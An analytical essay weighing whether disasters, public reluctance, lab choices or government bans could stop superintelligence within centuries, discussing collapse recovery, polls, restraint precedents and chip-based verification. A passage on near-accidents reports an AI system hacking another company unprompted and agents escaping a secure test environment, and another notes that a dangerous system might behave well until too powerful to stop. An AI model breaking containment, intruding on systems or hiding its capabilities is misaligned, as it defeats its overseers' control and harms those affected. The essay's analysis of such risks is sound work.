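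In a 2019–2020 draft on recovery from collapse, Luisa Rodriguez used a different method and got a much wider range. Industrialisation began independently only once, so we can infer little from history about how often the right conditions arise. She guessed that they take about 10,000 years to arise, or 90,000 on a pessimistic view. She then assumed that survivors would industrialise 3 to 90 times faster than their ancestors, because they would have books, tools and old engines to learn from. Dividing 10,000 years by these factors gives roughly her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 gives roughly her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000.

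She also put the chance that humanity would eventually recover at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. A recovery that took 20,000 years would count, so this is much weaker evidence for superintelligence within centuries than it sounds. She counted only the risk that a natural threat would wipe people out before they recovered, which she took to be about 1 in 870,000 a year. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

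A collapse to hunting and gathering would therefore very probably be a defeat. A collapse to a pre-industrial level is harder to classify. Jehn's figure of 500 years would make it a defeat too, but China cut the share of its workforce in agriculture from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, using knowledge and technology from countries that had already industrialised. Jehn thinks survivors of a global collapse would lack this help. Rodriguez thinks libraries and abandoned machines would provide some of it, at least if people used them while someone still remembered how they worked. If she is right, recovery within a century or two seems possible, although the survivors would have less coal that was easy to mine than the first industrialists had.

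Several short collapses could do as much damage as one long one. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, assuming that civilisation restarts within 100 years of a collapse. In one scenario, with the baseline settings, resources run out after 240 years. The society loses four fifths of its technological capacity and lies dormant for a century. It then restarts with a tenth of its original resources, which last 24 years before the next collapse, so its technology never regains the earlier peak. Because the settings are assumptions, we can't use the simulation to estimate how likely such a cycle is. But it is a reason not to assume that a collapse merely delays a civilisation that restarts quickly.

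### How likely is a disaster on that scale?

The best-known estimates are for disasters much smaller than one that would defeat the argument. In a survey described in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, experts gave a median probability of 5 per cent that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least ten million people by 2045. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate geopolitical predictions, gave 1 per cent. If we assume the same risk in every twenty-year period, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in 300 years is 54 per cent using the experts' figure and 14 per cent using the superforecasters'.

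A war that killed ten million people would probably not be a defeater. The Second World War killed several times as many and sped up the development of computers. To be a defeater, a disaster would also have to cause destruction almost everywhere, since AI research could otherwise continue in the countries that escaped.

A nuclear war could devastate even countries that nobody had bombed, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. This is called nuclear winter. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a median 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and experts gave 8 per cent. Uncertainty about nuclear winter was a major reason participants disagreed about the risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* suggests that people could get through a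 nuclear winter by growing unusual foods such as algae, but warns that there has been very little research on this.

Forecasts of rare events can also differ widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploded over London. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. That question was much narrower than one about global war, but the spread is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single forecast.

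A pandemic would kill people but leave libraries, power stations and chip factories intact. The Black Death killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europeans. Rodriguez reports an argument that it left some survivors with up to twice the resources they had before, and that higher wages then encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines. An equally deadly modern pandemic might do more harm to technology, since chip-making depends on specialists who are hard to replace. But the survivors would have working machines to study, so a pandemic would probably be a defeater only if it had a far higher death toll, or caused a long breakdown of order that let the machines and the knowledge decay.

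### Prinz's argument that doom is predictable

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), Prinz argued that a disaster is likely, given what believers in a singularity accept. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument. If a singularity is likely, Prinz reasoned, it has probably happened already, and the superintelligent beings it produced can simulate whole civilisations. Simulated people will then greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, so humans are probably simulated. Their creators would probably destroy humanity before it reached AI++ and became a threat.

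It is not contradictory to argue from the likelihood of a singularity to the conclusion that humans won't have one, because one singularity in the simulators' own world would be enough for the argument. But people think a singularity is likely because of what they know about brains and computers in this world. If this world is a simulation, it may be a poor guide to the world outside.

The step to "humans are probably simulated" also needs an extra assumption. As Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, explains, Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three claims is true:

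1. Humans are very likely to die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
3. Humans are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If a singularity is likely, that counts against the first claim but doesn't settle the second. Harris reports that Bostrom estimated the probability that humans live in a simulation at around 20 per cent, and that Chalmers estimated it at roughly 25 per cent in 2022. By either estimate, the risk of the doom Prinz describes is at most about one in four, even if simulators always destroy civilisations that might threaten them.

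Chalmers had some sympathy with the simulation argument, but he doubted that simulators would destroy the people in their simulations. He expected the great majority of simulations to run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might leave millions of them running overnight and collect the statistics at the end, much as scientists do with simulations now. The danger to the simulators is leakage, in which something inside a simulation affects the world outside. Chalmers thought this danger was greatest when somebody was watching, and that simulators could probably find ways to make unobserved simulations fairly safe. They would then have little reason to destroy the people inside.

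This reply does not rule out the outcome Prinz predicted, because one simple safety mechanism would be a program that halts any simulation in which AI++ is about to appear, with no need for an observer. But simulators who wanted to study superintelligence would have to let some simulations reach it. Nobody knows enough about simulators' aims to say which is more likely, so Prinz's argument gives a reason to allow for this kind of disaster but not to expect it. Greene later raised a related worry that attempts to find out whether the world is a simulation might lead simulators to end it.

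Chalmers was content to leave the more ordinary disasters Prinz raised, such as disease and weapons, to the "absent defeaters" clause. That is a fair defence of his argument, but anyone who wants to forecast superintelligence without the clause would have to show either that such disasters are unlikely or that people would recover from them in time.

### Disasters caused by AI

The disasters on Chalmers's list include ones caused by AI, which could happen well before AI reaches the level of AI++. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without being conscious, hostile or better than humans at everything. A system might pursue a badly specified goal, or it might work as intended for someone who wants to do harm. Competition might also push companies into deploying unsafe systems.

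They add that an argument for extinction has to show how the harm would begin, why it would spread, why attempts to stop it would fail, and why people scattered across the world could not survive or adapt. Evidence that AI can cause serious harm supports only the first of these steps.

One of Chalmers's examples is a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed mainly to destroy the planet, and secondarily to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one of them succeeds. How far this intelligence explosion would get depends on how hard the planet is to destroy. If the first AI+ could destroy it alone, there would never be an AI++. The series would reach superintelligence only if all the less intelligent systems had failed.

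Human extinction would not necessarily defeat the forecast. If AI+ systems outlived humanity and could keep power stations and chip factories running, they might go on to build AI++. They might also build it after what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent human disempowerment, in which people may survive, and even prosper, but lose any meaningful influence over the future of civilisation. A disaster that killed far fewer people but wrecked every chip factory would be a greater obstacle to superintelligence.

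If superintelligence never arrives, whether that is good news for people who fear it depends on the reason. Suppose two forecasters both see a 30 per cent chance that there will be no superintelligence. The first thinks that, in those cases, progress would level off and leave people with useful machines slightly above the human level. The second thinks that an AI+ would help someone release a pathogen that killed nearly everybody. They agree about how likely superintelligence is, but the second forecaster's 30 per cent should not reassure people who fear it.

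An AI disaster could also leave the laboratories intact but change people's minds. Suppose an AI system shuts down the power grids of several countries for a month, and thousands of people die. The engineers could return to work on AI+ as soon as the power came back. If they don't, because the public has turned against the project or governments have banned it, the lasting defeater is motivational, even though a disaster caused it. The kind of defeater affects how long the interruption lasts. After physical destruction, rebuilding factories and training engineers takes time, however keen people are to continue, while a change of mind could end with the next election or last for generations.

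### Does success make disaster more likely?

The risk of an AI-caused disaster depends partly on whether premises 1 and 2 are true, because an AI+ can cause a disaster only if somebody has built one. The risk of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on progress in AI. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of AI+, and that AI causes a defeating disaster in 20 per cent of the cases where there is AI+ and in 2 per cent of the cases where there isn't. The overall risk of an AI-caused disaster is then 11 per cent. A forecaster who treated this risk as independent of AI+ would put the chance of getting AI+ and avoiding disaster at 0.5 × 0.89, or 44.5 per cent. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent.

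A disaster caused by AI would not be evidence against the singularity argument. If an AI+ destroyed civilisation, any survivors would know that people had been able to build one. Similarly, Prinz thinks humans are in danger from simulators because a singularity is likely.

If generations of AI follow one another quickly, wars and pandemics have less time to interrupt the series, but people also have less time to develop safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and people's ability to control them, which widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. They admit that neither has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still be more than adequate.

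More capable AI might also make some disasters less likely, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines faster, so greater capability could either raise or lower the risk of disasters in general. But it seems more likely to raise than lower the risk of disasters that AI itself causes, at least where safeguards do not improve at the same pace.

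## Might people not want to build superintelligence?

Even in a peaceful world with plenty of chips and money, superintelligence could fail to arrive because the people able to build it don't want to. Chalmers calls this disinclination and distinguishes it from active prevention, in which someone stops others from building it. Disinclination would include a company's directors dropping their AI+ project because they have come to fear it, whereas a government closing the project while the directors still want to continue would be active prevention.

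Public reluctance to build superintelligence is not in itself a defeater, because few people who answer opinion polls could build an AI system. But voters can press governments to stop the builders, which would be active prevention. They can also make the builders less willing by refusing to buy from them, invest in them or work for them, which could lead to disinclination.

Chalmers suggests that most people may become disinclined to create AI or AI+ "as the event draws closer". He doesn't say why, but one possible reason is that people can admire a distant technology without risking anything, whereas a near one threatens particular jobs. But people also come to rely on useful products, and they may not notice which new version is the first to count as AI or AI+.

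### What the public wants

American polls fit Chalmers's suggestion so far. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 50 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 per cent expected AI to do them more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025.

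Those questions were about AI in general. The most detailed poll on superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. In the week to 5 October 2025, the firm questioned 2,000 American adults online. It described "superhuman AI" to them as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and then asked how people should develop it, if at all:

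- 30 per cent said that nobody should ever develop it.
- 34 per cent said that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe.
- 16 per cent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.
- Most of the rest had mixed views.

The description also mentioned enormous benefits, extreme risks and the possibility that AI could go from expert to superhuman level within weeks. So the poll measured how people react to a short briefing, which may differ from what they thought before. The definition is closer to AI+ than to AI++, since it doesn't require AI to be nearly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice.

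When the Future of Life Institute announced the results, it quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development "as quickly as possible". But the other 95 per cent include about 11 per cent who were happy with normal commercial development, as well as people with no clear opinion.

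When Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a blunter question in late September 2026, 58 per cent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The firm had changed both the question and the group it surveyed, so the drop from 64 per cent doesn't show that opposition fell.

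When pollsters offer an alternative to stopping altogether, more people choose the alternative. Quinnipiac gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do, and 47 per cent chose to slow down, while 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban by 66 to 21 per cent.

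Most of this opposition is therefore conditional. If researchers found a convincing way to make superintelligence safe forty years from now, the 34 per cent who want safety confirmed first would presumably drop their objection, with centuries left before Chalmers's deadline. Only the 30 per cent who said "never" hold a view that would defeat the forecast if everyone able to build superintelligence shared it and kept to it.

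These polls are also all American. A lasting defeat would need similar reluctance in every country able to build superintelligence, including China.

### What AI researchers want

Researchers' opinions matter more, since some of them could build superintelligence. The largest recent survey of their attitudes is O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues' *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), which had 4,260 respondents. Of these, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks are greater. When asked for their single biggest worry, only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence.

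The survey asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it left undefined, is inevitable, but not whether anyone should build superintelligence. Some 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is only a correlation, but it would make sense for that belief to weaken restraint, because people gain little by refusing to build something they expect others to build anyway.

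O'Donovan and colleagues also report a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Given a choice of priorities, 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The other 23 per cent put AGI first. If a similar share of the whole field would do the same, that is more than enough people to staff several laboratories.

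Both surveys are limited as evidence about the people who build AI. O'Donovan and colleagues sent out their survey in the summer of 2024, before much of the recent progress, and fewer than one in twelve of those invited completed it. Over three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, whereas companies build the most capable systems. There is some evidence that people in the industry are keener. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 52 per cent of those who said they worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, although a sample of 2,000 ordinary adults can't have included many of them.

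### The Statement on Superintelligence and the data-centre votes

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the first signatories included five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. (Transformer notes that the institute gives money to its publisher.)

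Unlike most polls, the statement is specifically about superintelligence, and its introduction praises other AI tools. It shows that people who agree on little else oppose building superintelligence. But signatories choose themselves, so their number doesn't measure how common their view is. They are also asking for active prevention, and someone can consistently support a ban that applies to everyone while continuing to build until one is in place.

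The votes on data centres in November 2026 had legal force but were not about superintelligence. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten American states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026). Someone with those complaints might not object to superintelligence if it were built somewhere else.

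Opposition to data centres may also be less firm than the votes suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57 per cent supported banning a local data centre if it operated without AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent. The votes are better evidence that AI companies can't count on the public to tolerate the buildings they need. If enough places refused, the cost of AI would rise and some companies might lose interest, but a company that loses a vote in one town can usually look for another.

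### It may take only one

Suppose that ten groups can build superintelligence and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, which leaves about a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Although the average group is strongly disinclined, the outcome depends on the most willing one. The table shows how the chance that at least one group goes ahead varies with the number of groups and how willing each is.

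| Capable groups | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 66% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

These chances also need to be given for a stated period. If three groups each have a 10 per cent chance of going ahead in any given decade, and every decade is independent of the last, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead within a century is 96 per cent.

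Superintelligence might be built by mistake even if every group able to build it wants to do what is best. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups that share this aim but judge imperfectly what is best. Suppose that building superintelligence would be harmful, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each group estimates this value with a random error, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and builds if its estimate is positive. A single group would build by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With ten groups, at least one would do so 82 per cent of the time, because the outcome depends on the group with the most optimistic error.

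Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that a group in this position give weight to what the others think. If nine competent groups have looked at the same evidence and declined, the tenth has good reason to suspect it has made a mistake. This advice helps only if the tenth group is trying to do what is best for everyone, not if it simply wants the profits.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Laboratories read the same research, hire from one another and face similar public pressure. If all ten groups always decided alike, the chance that anyone went ahead would be 10 per cent, not 65. But rivalry can link their decisions in a more dangerous way. Suppose that three companies would each prefer that nobody built superintelligence, but would rather build it themselves than see a rival do so. If each expects the others to go ahead, all three will build it. A company is disinclined in Chalmers's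 sense only if it would hold back given what it expects its rivals to do, and these companies each have a strong enough motive to go ahead.

### How many groups could do it?

The best reason to doubt the figure of ten is that very few organisations can build the most capable AI. A project needs billions of dollars, huge numbers of chips and a large expert staff, so it also needs the consent of many people who don't run it. If only three groups are capable, and each has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. Three groups can also talk to one another far more easily than fifty.

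The number of groups able to build superintelligence is unlikely to stay small for centuries, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability is falling fast. Even if the present leaders chose not to build it, many later groups would have to make the same choice for it to remain unbuilt, and some of those groups might have formed precisely because the leaders had stopped.

Groups capable of building superintelligence are also not a random sample of humanity. An organisation that thought superintelligence a terrible idea would probably not have acquired the vast supply of chips and hundreds of AI researchers needed to build it, so the groups at the frontier are likely to be much keener on it than the public. A 10 per cent chance would be a reasonable guess only if something had changed their minds.

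### What the leading laboratories want

Several AI companies now openly aim to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections* (January 2025) that the company was beginning to aim for it. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg set out a plan to bring it to everyone who uses Meta's products. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, promised to release no product before superintelligence. These companies may mean something less than AI++ by "superintelligence", but they clearly mean more than human-level AI.

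Anthropic has a more conditional motive. It has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. This reason to build applies only while the company expects others to build.

Companies have a commercial motive to build superintelligence, because a system that could do almost any intellectual work better than people would be worth a large share of what the world now pays for that work. They can also earn money before they get there, by selling each improvement along the way. A company could therefore reach AI+ without ever deciding to, by releasing a slightly better system every few months. If it stopped, it would lose customers and investors to its rivals.

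In September 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories showed some reluctance. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that development should slow.

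This was a change from January, when, by Quartz's account, Amodei had argued in an essay that the prize was too great for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down. But the laboratories had agreed only to slow down. Amodei wanted to give safety work time to catch up, and he wrote that "progress will still seem fast". Within days, as ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown. President Trump opposed one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Even if the laboratories keep their word, such a slowdown would delay superintelligence by years, which makes almost no difference to a forecast measured in centuries.

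### Technologies that people have given up

People have mostly passed up some technologies that they could have pursued and had strong incentives to pursue. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls these "resisted technological temptations". Its examples include geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint has been more common than people tend to think. One reason to believe him is that abandoned projects are less visible than existing technologies and easier to forget.

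In some cases, restraint was voluntary but brief. In 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers complied, and the pause lasted less than a year. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. This delay resembles what most Americans seem to want for AI.

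Other technologies disappeared because they weren't worth the money. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 until 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. Many countries restricted such flights over land. Airlines could still have flown them over the oceans, but the aircraft were expensive to run and ordinary jets were good enough. Superintelligence might likewise not be built if cheaper, somewhat less intelligent systems could do everything customers would pay for. That seems unlikely to remain true for centuries, since some customers would still want to cure diseases or win wars that the cheaper systems could not.

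Nuclear weapons show that widespread restraint may not be enough to keep a technology from being built. Sweden worked towards a bomb after the Second World War but gave up in the 1960s, and many other countries that could have built one never did. Yet nine countries have nuclear weapons. A technology exists once one country has built it, however many others refuse.

Geoengineering looks like a closer match to superintelligence, because one group could start doing it alone. For years, researchers at Harvard planned a small experiment to release reflective particles high in the atmosphere. They met strong opposition and abandoned it in 2024 without releasing any. By then a start-up called Make Sunsets was already launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits" to pay for them. Its releases were far too small to affect the climate, so people are still resisting the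 temptation to try geoengineering on a larger scale. But no company stands to earn much from a cooler planet, whereas AI companies expect to profit from each more capable system.

These examples aren't enough to estimate how often restraint lasts. We would need a list of all the technologies that once looked tempting, including those that people resisted for a while and then adopted. Most of the known cases are also only a few decades old. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, but thirty years of restraint is weak evidence about the next three hundred. Cloning a person is also easier to refuse than one more improvement to a computer program, because it is a single, recognisable act.

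Scientists nearly reached a consensus against editing the genes of human embryos to produce children, at least until the method was safe. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway, and that twin girls had been born. Most of his colleagues around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

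## Could governments prevent it, and for how long?

Chalmers reports in a footnote that when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, they considered whether the American government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. Chalmers adds that, on this reasoning, AI+ would be risky for the United States, but AI+ developed by China, for example, would be far riskier, so one might even expect an arms race.

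The West Point argument is about a country that stops alone, so it doesn't rule out an agreement under which rivals stop together. Chalmers doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely, but his forecast covers only a few centuries, so an agreement wouldn't have to last forever to prove it wrong. Few treaties have lasted even a few centuries, though. Prevention would also have to work in advance, and the court that imprisoned He Jiankui sentenced him more than a year after the gene-edited twins were born.

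### What a lasting ban would require

Cappelen and colleagues want the ban behind their "cultural plateau" to protect humanity for thousands of years, so they look for one that governments would continue to support. They consider banning systems more powerful than existing ones, banning machine learning altogether, and banning programming languages as well. The first ban would have a fuzzy boundary. The wider bans are easier to define, but they take away more of what people value, so more people would want to end them.

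Any such ban faces three challenges. People disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. Governments and companies have a lot to gain from AI, and it gets harder to give up as people build it into their work and institutions. Developers are also in a race, so governments might fail to agree to stop even if they all thought AI too dangerous.

The first challenge has shrunk since Cappelen and colleagues wrote. They quote a 2024 interview in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was no emergency, only "a line on a graph" that a few people believed in. By September 2026, he was calling for a global slowdown. But the race is as intense as ever, and AI is more useful than it was in 2024.

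Cappelen and colleagues see three paths to a ban. On the first, people reflect and decide that the research is too dangerous, much as they came to abolish slavery. Rulers could also reach this decision out of self-interest, if they saw that AI would disrupt an order that favours them. That ban might last longer, since the rulers would continue to have the same reason to keep it. On the second path, AI systems persuade people to impose the ban, which could happen only once those systems were already very capable. On the third, which they consider one of the most plausible, accidents lead people to impose it.

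### Which accidents would lead to a ban?

An accident could convince people that the danger is real. It could also help governments coordinate by drawing everyone's attention to one particular ban, such as a ban on the capability that caused the harm. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to have these effects if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if no simple change to the system would have prevented it. Otherwise people will blame the operator, or assume that engineers can fix the fault.

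Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose that over the next century a small accident has a 90 per cent chance of happening and a 1 per cent chance of leading to a ban if it does. Suppose these chances are 20 and 20 per cent for a medium accident, and 2 and 70 per cent for a very large one. The chance of a ban is then about 0.9 per cent from the small accident, 4 per cent from the medium one and 1.4 per cent from the very large one. These numbers are invented, but they show how a medium accident could be the most likely cause of a ban.

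Cappelen and colleagues suggest that near-accidents might be enough, and there were some in 2026. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, and that the company was pausing training for the second time. AI systems clearly caused these incidents, but the harm was limited, and a developer can treat an escape as a security fault to repair before carrying on. The incidents led to pauses and lawsuits, but not to a ban.

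### Airships and nuclear power

Cappelen and colleagues say that the Hindenburg disaster ended airship development and that nuclear accidents made it significantly harder to build reactors. Neither is a good example of a lasting worldwide ban.

The Hindenburg burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. Britain had already given up on passenger airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, and by 1939 an American airline was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane. The US Navy kept flying smaller airships until the 1960s. The disaster probably hastened the end of a technology that was already losing to a better one. It also lacked one of the three features, because filling the airship with helium instead of hydrogen would have prevented the fire. (The Germans used hydrogen because the United States controlled the helium supply and restricted exports.)

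The nuclear example is better, but Cappelen and colleagues overstate it. They write that nobody has built an American nuclear power plant from scratch since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That is true only of new sites. Two new reactors began operating in 2023 and 2024 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which already had two older ones. American utilities had also been cancelling reactors for several years before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

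Elsewhere, accidents did lead to national bans. Italians voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima and closed its last reactors in 2023. But mainland China had no nuclear power stations at the time of Chernobyl and has built more than fifty reactors since. If the same happened with superintelligence, a few countries would give it up and another would build it.

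Cappelen and colleagues admit that even very large numbers of deaths don't guarantee a ban. Air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and cars kill over a million, yet cars and most of the devices that pollute the air remain legal. They also say that none of their successful examples has lasted anything like a thousand years. Prevention for a few centuries would be enough to defeat Chalmers's forecast, but none of these examples has lasted even one century.

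### Precaution

The philosopher Vredenburgh agrees that accidents are a more promising route to a ban than reflection. Supporters of a ban might hope that politicians will apply the precautionary principle, which says roughly that nobody should choose a policy with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. But the principle leaves open whether it applies to each decision separately or to a whole series of decisions.

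Suppose that each new AI model adds a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe, and that a regulator bans any model with a risk above one in a hundred. After 200 models, the total risk is about 2 per cent, twice the limit, but the regulator has banned none of them because it assessed each one separately. Vredenburgh expects politicians to look at decisions too narrowly, as they have with climate change.

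In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a point about politics. They argue that an ideal regulator would also consider that each year of development makes later development harder to stop, and that the accumulated risk must cross the threshold at some point. This seems right, but it doesn't help a regulator recognise when that point has come. They add that a precautionary European ban on AI development would make little difference while the United States and China continued.

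Vredenburgh also doubts that we can rely on accidents, because some dangers build up without causing any. Before a financial crisis, banks can run down their cash reserves for years without trouble, because a bank that runs short can borrow from the others. By the time one failure spreads to the rest, the system is fragile. If people came to depend on AI in a similar way, there might be no small accident to warn them. She suggests testing how well social systems would withstand a shock, as central banks have done with commercial banks since the 2008 crisis.

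Vredenburgh's other worry is moral. A regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of an accident is using the victims as a means to an end, while one who doesn't intend any accident has to rely on luck to get one that is severe enough to cause a ban but not severe enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they proposed only to respond to accidents, not to cause them. But her worry has some basis in their original paper, where they also said that people who take this strategy seriously may have reason to prefer making developers pay for harm afterwards to requiring licences beforehand, partly because licences prevent more accidents.

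### Unrest over automation

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, raise a more basic problem with a ban based on accidents. There may be no warning, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They think unemployment is a better basis for a ban. If AI replaced workers very quickly, labour movements in many countries could demand a halt, and companies could not dismiss mass unemployment as a technical fault. Speed matters to their argument because workers who lose their jobs gradually are more likely to blame themselves, and governments can calm them with small concessions.

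They admit that this strategy might mean allowing or even hastening automation that hurts many people, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make international cooperation harder. They also admit that AI might become dangerous before it had replaced many workers, but they argue that a lot of automation should come first because investors will keep paying for larger models only if earlier ones make money. But AI companies have raised vast sums on the expectation of later profits, so it is far from certain that automation will come first.

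Cappelen and colleagues reply that unrest over automation has usually delayed new machines, and that they know of no good example where it led to a permanent ban. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, failed to stop mechanisation. The nearest thing to an exception is New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol, which Cappelen and colleagues attribute to worries about automation, though the law stresses the risk of fire. Oregon had a similar law from 1951 until 2023. New Jersey's has lasted more than 75 years, probably in part because it costs drivers little and self-service in neighbouring states doesn't undermine it. A national ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would be very costly, and a single country without one could make it pointless.

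Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that unrest would spread across borders, since unhappy American workers have little influence on Chinese policy. A country that kept developing AI while others stopped could expect its economy to grow much faster than theirs. Rapid automation might increase support for a ban, but it would also make AI harder to remove from the economy. They don't know which effect would be stronger.

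Sterri and Skjelbred count temporary moratoria as bans because they would give researchers time to make AI safe. If unrest led to a twenty-year moratorium, their strategy would have achieved a good deal, but Chalmers's forecast would hardly change.

### Checking compliance through chips

A government that agrees to stop will want to know whether its rivals have stopped too. Most proposals for checking this rely on computer chips, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Cappelen and colleagues mention a scheme that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* It has three parts:

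- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model that the chip is training.
- Developers keep records of each training run, and inspectors check the snapshots against them.
- Inspectors track the sale of chips, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. A country might have a million chips and secretly use 1 per cent of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors checked 500 chips at random, the chance of missing every chip used for the run would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. But they can sample only the chips they know about, so the scheme depends heavily on tracking sales.

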